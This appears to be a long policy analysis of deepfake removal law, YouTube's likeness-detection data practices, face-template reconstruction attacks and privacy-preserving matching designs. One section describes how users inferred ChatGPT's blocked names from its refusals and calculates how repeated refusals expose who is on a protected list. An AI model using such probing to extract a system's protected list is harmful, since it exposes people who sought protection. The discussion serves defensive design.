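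### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, is the main American law on removing intimate fakes. It covers intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and gave platforms that mainly host users' content until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. It does not cover non-intimate fakes, such as one of Kessling taking a bribe.

A platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request. Playboy's removal page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, lists four requirements for a request: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The 48 hours start when the platform receives the request, not when someone posts the image. If Kessling finds and reports a fake a month after it was posted, it could be online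 for 32 days even if the platform complies fully.

Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of Federal Trade Commission advice, says platforms must also remove copies within 48 hours. The Act itself requires only reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies." A cryptographic hash can find exact duplicates, but it's less clear whether a cropped or compressed version counts as identical. A platform that used perceptual hashes would protect Kessling better than one that did only what the narrowest reading requires. Under either reading, a newly generated fake would need a new request.

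The FTC enforces the removal duty and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to report platforms that miss the removal deadline. These steps don't show how often platforms comply, and reporting a platform to the agency doesn't itself get the image removed.

TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* describes one set of seizures in 2026. Seizing a website can remove many images at once, including images their subjects never found, but the operators may return under another name. The seizures are also little evidence of how quickly ordinary platforms answer removal requests from private people.

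### Mistaken and abusive removals

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, like the NO FAKES bill, gives platforms a stronger reason to remove material than to keep it, because a platform that removes lawful material in good faith has legal protection. The Act has no procedure for uploaders to contest a removal, while the bill does.

Most intimate fakes have no legitimate use that a mistaken removal would harm. The people most at risk from mistaken removals are probably adult performers, whose lawful work someone could report out of malice, and journalists who publish newsworthy images. To protect privacy, StopNCII gives companies only a hash, so they can't tell whether it came from an intimate picture until they find a match and someone looks at it.

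YouTube's claims cover a much wider range of videos, including political ones, so abuse could do more damage to public debate. A copyright dispute shows how claims can be abused. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which retells a 404 Media investigation, describes a company that claimed to own the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a traditional Bulgarian song. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company withdrew the claim within minutes of a reporter's email.

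That is one case under a different procedure, so it doesn't show how often likeness claims are wrong. Likeness detection also has safeguards that should help. People have to verify their identity to enroll, and a claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel. Social Media Today suggests that this may reassure creators who fear malicious claims. A creator whose video is blocked can still lose viewers and income.

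Identity checks also can't stop Kessling from misusing a claim under her own name. If a resident filmed her taking a real bribe, she could insist that the video was AI-made. The resident could dispute the claim by saying the recording is real, but YouTube would have to decide whom to believe. If the video stayed blocked during the review, even a correct decision might come after the election.

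## What the list of protected people costs in privacy

To keep Marta Kessling's face out of its pictures, a company has to collect and store biometric data about her, meaning measurements of her body that can identify her. It also has to run a program that uses this data to recognize her in other people's pictures. She has to provide this data even if she enrolled because she wanted companies to know less about her. Someone could also use the same program and registry to find her in a photograph of a protest or a clinic waiting room.

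### What YouTube collects and how long it keeps it

YouTube publishes detailed terms for the data it collects through likeness detection. After checking Kessling's identity document, it would store her selfie video, her full legal name and her template under one identifier.

YouTube keeps this information for up to three years after she last signed in. Each sign-in restarts the three years, so YouTube could hold her data for decades if she keeps using her account. She can turn the tool off at any time, and YouTube then deletes all three items. But Google also stores information from her identity document in her payments profile, which she has to delete separately.

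If a person who has enrolled asks YouTube to remove a video, the staff who review the request may see a frame from her selfie video. If several people enroll through one channel, everyone authorized to review the channel's matches can see their legal names, which could be a problem for a performer who uses a stage name. By enrolling, she also agrees to let YouTube process the sound in her videos so that it can search for her voice.

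A separate option lets YouTube use her face and voice templates to improve its detection models, and she can withdraw that permission later. YouTube says it doesn't train Google's generative models on enrollment data without consent. Rijo described the same retention period and separate training option in November 2026.

The scan also covers people who never enrolled, including children. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that don't match an enrolled person, and that the tool can't identify anyone else. But this limit exists only because the list has no templates for other people. If someone added a template of a boy in the background of a video, the same scan could find him in later uploads.

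### The dispute over training and identity documents

In late 2025, critics objected that YouTube had tied the tool to Google's general privacy policy. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI training* (2025) summarizes a CNBC report in which experts warned that the policy could allow biometric data to be used for AI training. Vermillio's *YouTube Exploiting Your Likeness is not a "False Alarm"* makes the same objection, though the company sells likeness protection and so has a commercial interest in the dispute. Loti, another security firm, also advised creators to be cautious, according to TechCentral.ie.

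YouTube called the concerns a "false alarm." In a reply quoted in an AI Incident Database account, it said that it used the data only to verify identities and run the feature, and that it might make the wording clearer. The critics didn't show that Google had trained a generative model on the data. The current terms address much of their objection, but they are a company policy that Google could change.

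Many creators disliked being asked for an identity document. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its 'industry-first' likeness detection tool* asks why YouTube needs one when it already has hours of video of their faces. The best answer is that the document makes it harder for an impostor to enroll someone else. That justifies checking a document once, but it doesn't explain why YouTube needs to keep the selfie video for years.

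Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports a broader worry that such tools will make it normal to hand biometric data to large platforms. It also quotes a creator who would be more willing to enroll if YouTube acted on reports. Creators can't easily judge whether the protection is worth handing over their data, because YouTube hasn't published how many fakes the tool misses or how many it removes.

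### What a thief could do with a template

*LBFTI (2026)*, a study of attacks on face templates, lists database leaks, insider breaches and interception in transit as ways an attacker could obtain a template. Kessling can replace a stolen password but not her face. The company could replace her template with one from a different recognition program, but the thief would still have the old one, which may contain enough information to reconstruct an image of her face.

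In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained a small network to convert templates into embeddings that an image generator can use. They made five pictures for each of 1,000 test faces, then checked whether four other recognition programs accepted the pictures as the right person. The acceptance rate averaged 83.7 percent for templates from one ordinary program and 77.2 percent for those from another. The thresholds were loose enough that about 1 percent of strangers would also have passed.

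The generator was a version of IP-Adapter, which people also use to copy faces from uploaded photographs. A thief might therefore be able to make fakes of Kessling without a photograph of her, by using the template that the company stored to prevent fakes.

Success depends heavily on whether the attacker knows which program made the template. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to build one attack that works on many kinds of template. For ArcFace templates, which they had used in training, 99.8 percent of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph and 76.1 percent matched other photographs of the same person. The second figure, which better measures general likeness, fell to 57.2 percent when the researchers lowered the allowed false-match rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

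For six kinds of template that the attack had not trained on, 35 to 47 percent of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph at the looser setting, and 19 to 21 percent matched other photographs. Earlier attacks mostly did no better than chance on these templates. Keeping the recognition program secret therefore gives some protection, but less than it used to. An older attack designed only for ArcFace did better on that program than the general one, matching other photographs 99.1 percent of the time.

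Some companies may try to protect templates by scrambling them. Han and colleagues tested three scrambling methods on templates from one program. The table shows the percentage of rebuilt faces that each of the four recognition programs accepted.

| Protection | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 90.7 | 66.5 | 76.9 |
| PolyProtect | 50.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
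| SlerpFace | 79.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 |

PolyProtect and SlerpFace helped a lot against three of the programs, while MLP-Hash helped much less. The test may be unfair to MLP-Hash because the researchers used the same random setting for everyone, and MLP-Hash is meant to scramble each person's template differently.

Splitting a template into pieces and storing them on different servers also gives weak protection. When Han and colleagues rebuilt faces from less than 30 percent of a template's numbers, ArcFace still accepted 32.5 percent of the faces, compared with 76.1 percent for complete templates. A company could instead add suitable random numbers to the template, then store the sums on one server and the random numbers on another. Neither server alone would hold useful information about the face.

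All these tests measured whether software accepted the rebuilt faces, so they don't show how often Kessling's neighbors would recognize her in them. A thief who also got her selfie video wouldn't need to rebuild her face.

### Using the registry to find people

The list can enable surveillance even if nobody steals it. A company that can find Kessling in fakes can also find her in real footage, and YouTube already warns enrolled people that it may show them real videos of themselves. An employee could misuse that ability, or a government could order the company to report every upload in which she appears.

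People who never enrolled are also at risk, because anyone who controls the system could add their face templates. The police could ask a company to enroll a protester from a photograph and wait for matches. The company could find the protester only in later uploads if it discarded unmatched faces, but it could immediately search years of old videos if it had kept an embedding of every face it scanned.

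Encryption can make such misuse harder, and access records can make it easier to detect, but neither makes it impossible. A strict rule on who can add a template may matter more than how the company stores it.

### How a refusal can reveal who is listed

The list itself can be sensitive. Suppose Kessling joined it after a former partner made sexual fakes of her. If he learned that she was on the list, he might conclude that she had found the fakes.

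Someone could learn who is on the list without a leak. Users discovered several of the names blocked in ChatGPT by typing them and watching the chat stop. An image service that told users "this person has asked for protection" would similarly let them check whether the person in a photograph they uploaded was on the list.

A vague refusal helps less than it seems to. Suppose one person in 1,000 is on the list, the service refuses a harmless edit for 95 percent of photographs of listed people, and it refuses the same edit for 2 percent of other photographs. After one refusal, the chance that the person is listed is

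0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.5 percent

If the service refuses two different photographs of her, and the errors are independent, the chance rises to about 69 percent. After three refusals it is about 99 percent.

The service could limit repeated attempts, but a patient user could spread them over several accounts. It could also keep its explanations vague, but honest users would then struggle to appeal when it blocks their own portraits. An opt-in service refuses to depict anyone by default, so a refusal doesn't reveal who is on a protected list, but a permitted picture reveals that the person has consented.

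The service shouldn't show users how closely a face matched. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space (2025)* describes attacks that rebuild a face from similarity scores alone, without access to the template.

### European and Illinois law

On a page about its AI avatars, YouTube acknowledges that face and voice data may count as biometric data in some jurisdictions. In the European Union, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies. A photograph alone usually doesn't count as biometric data, but a template made to recognize a specific person does.

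The most relevant exception in European law is explicit consent, which a person can give when she enrolls. A company that made templates of politicians' faces from news photographs, to protect them before they had heard of the service, couldn't rely on consent. The law therefore makes it harder to protect people who haven't asked for protection.

The law is less clear about everyone else in the scanned pictures. YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for the others. Legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary personal data, but they aren't among the exceptions in Article 9. YouTube's approach seems to depend on the argument that checking a stranger's face against the list without finding a match doesn't count as processing it to identify her.

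The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took a stricter view in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It said, for example, that a hotel using face recognition to spot VIP guests who have agreed to it would be acting unlawfully unless every other guest the system scanned had also consented. The guidelines don't bind courts, but a service that compares every uploaded face with a registry is in much the same position as the hotel. Checking generated pictures should raise the problem less often, because many of the faces don't belong to a real person.

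The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints. A company must tell people in writing what it collects, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must destroy the data when the original purpose ends or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. YouTube's retention period closely resembles the three-year limit.

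People can sue over a violation without showing any further harm, and can recover $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Since 2024, a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly scans their face in the same way.

An American court has been less protective of people who never enrolled. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued the company for scanning his face in friends' photographs to check for matches with users. A federal appeals court ruled that the "face signatures" this produced couldn't identify him, so the Illinois law didn't cover them. YouTube could make a similar argument about the people it scans who haven't enrolled.

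### Designs that reveal less

A company can reduce these risks in several ways, most of which it can combine.

| Design | What it keeps private | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash a picture on the person's device | The picture, her name and her face | It finds only copies of that picture |
| Store documents, names and templates separately | The links between them, if a thief gets only one | A company that controls them all can rejoin them |
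| Delete the selfie video early | The video | She may have to record another when the company changes its face program |
| Match encrypted templates | The stored templates | Anyone allowed to search can still identify people |
| Use private set intersection | Everything except the matches | It is hard to use with faces |
| Ban harmful content, whoever appears | Her identity, because there is no registry | It can't stop a false but ordinary-looking scene |

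Encrypted matching uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two servers. One stores the encrypted templates and does the calculations, and the other holds the secret key.

Suppose templates had four numbers, and Kessling's was (0.7, −0.5, 0.1, 0.5). The system keeps the three numbers furthest from zero, replaces them with 1 or −1 according to their sign, and replaces the other with 0. Her template becomes (1, −1, 0, 1). The first server encrypts these values and stores

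E(1), E(−1), E(0), E(1)

where E means "encrypted." The same number looks different each time the server encrypts it, so a thief can't tell which values are equal.

A new picture then produces the embedding (0.7, −0.5, 0.5, 0.1), which becomes (1, −1, 1, 0). To compare the two, the server adds Kessling's first value, subtracts her second, adds her third and ignores her fourth:

E(1) − E(−1) + E(0) = E(2)

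The first server can do this without learning that the answer is 2. It sends the encrypted result to the second server, which decrypts it and divides by 3, the number of values kept, to get a similarity of 0.67. If that is the highest score on the list and exceeds the threshold, the second server returns Kessling's position on the list, and the first server looks up her name.

The unencrypted similarity would have been 0.84, so the rounding made a large difference in this tiny example. For embeddings with 512 numbers, Kim and colleagues show that the most accurate rounding they analyzed is very likely to change the similarity by less than 0.111.

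Search times were measured with a million random templates on a desktop processor. Accuracy was measured separately on a collection of photographs, with a threshold at which one search in 100 for an unlisted person would produce a false match.

| Version | Time per search | Storage | Listed people correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 0.063 seconds | 2 GB | 96.42% |
| IDFace, slower setting | 0.753 seconds | 6.6 GB | 95.95% |
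| IDFace, faster setting | 0.126 seconds | 4.1 GB | 95.19% |

At these speeds, a service that checked a million pictures a day would need about nine such processors with the slower setting, two with the faster one, or one without encryption. That seems affordable for a large company. The faster setting is less accurate, raising the share of missed people from 3.6 to 4.8 percent, an increase of about a third.

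One false match per 100 searches would also be far too many for a popular service. At one in 10,000, the unencrypted system identified only 65.6 percent of listed people, while the slower version of IDFace identified 68.4 percent. Encryption shouldn't improve recognition, so the test probably can't measure small differences at that rate.

IDFace protects the stored templates if a thief copies the first server's database but not the key. It doesn't encrypt the embedding of the new picture, and the first server stores each person's identifier beside their encrypted template. If a company used real names as identifiers, a leak of that database would still reveal who was listed. Separating the two servers would add little protection if one employee could control both.

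*Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also encrypts the new face. In one version, the person searching learns only whether the face matches someone on the list. A search takes less than a second with tens of thousands of templates on one graphics processor, or with about half a million on up to eight. A malicious user could still recover information about the templates by sending many specially constructed searches.

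Private set intersection lets two organizations find the items their lists have in common without revealing the rest. An image service could use it to compare its uploads with a charity's list of picture hashes. Ordinary versions need exact matches, but two photographs of Kessling produce slightly different embeddings. Fuzzy versions accept items within a chosen distance of each other. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzy version that is 9 to 145 times faster than two earlier methods.

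That speed may not help much with faces. Yang and colleagues assume that each item's matching range is separate from every other item's in at least one coordinate, so two items must differ there by more than twice the matching distance. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity threshold of 0.33 corresponds to a distance of

√(2 − 2 × 0.33) ≈ 1.16

Two templates would therefore have to differ by more than 2.32 in some coordinate. But each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 2. A company would have to represent faces differently to use this method.

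*Head Count (2026)* converts face embeddings into binary codes, then compares encrypted sets of codes from two cameras to estimate how many people passed both. The server sees only encrypted data. The method is still meant for monitoring crowds, so private matching can make surveillance less intrusive without ending it.

### One shared registry or many

Kessling would find it much easier to enroll once than to send her identity document to every company. A shared registry could also afford better identity checks, and she could correct a mistake in one place.

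It would reduce the number of places a thief could attack, too. If 20 companies each had a 1 percent chance of a breach in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose her data would be

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent

A single registry with the same security would have a 1 percent chance of being breached. But one breach would expose everyone on it, and such a large collection would attract more determined attackers. The lower risk would disappear if the registry sent each company a copy of the templates.

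If the registry kept the templates and let companies send it faces to check, its operator could learn who appears in pictures across many services. Encrypting the faces would prevent this, but De Micheli and colleagues acknowledge that their system would need either a shared decryption key or a separate encrypted copy of the database for each company. One careless company could expose a shared key. A malicious series of searches would also be hard to detect, since a popular image service might send a million legitimate ones a day.

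Mistakes would also spread to every participating service. An impostor who enrolled as Kessling could give consent in her name on all of them at once. If the system mistook another woman's face for Kessling's, every service might refuse to generate portraits of that woman.

Companies can share picture hashes like StopNCII's with less risk, because the hashes contain no face template. For faces, a reasonable compromise would be to share the identity check but not the templates. One trusted organization could examine Kessling's identity document, delete its copy, and give her a signed confirmation to show to any company she chose. She would still have to enroll with each company separately, but fewer companies would hold her document, and she could give her template only to the few services where she most needed protection.
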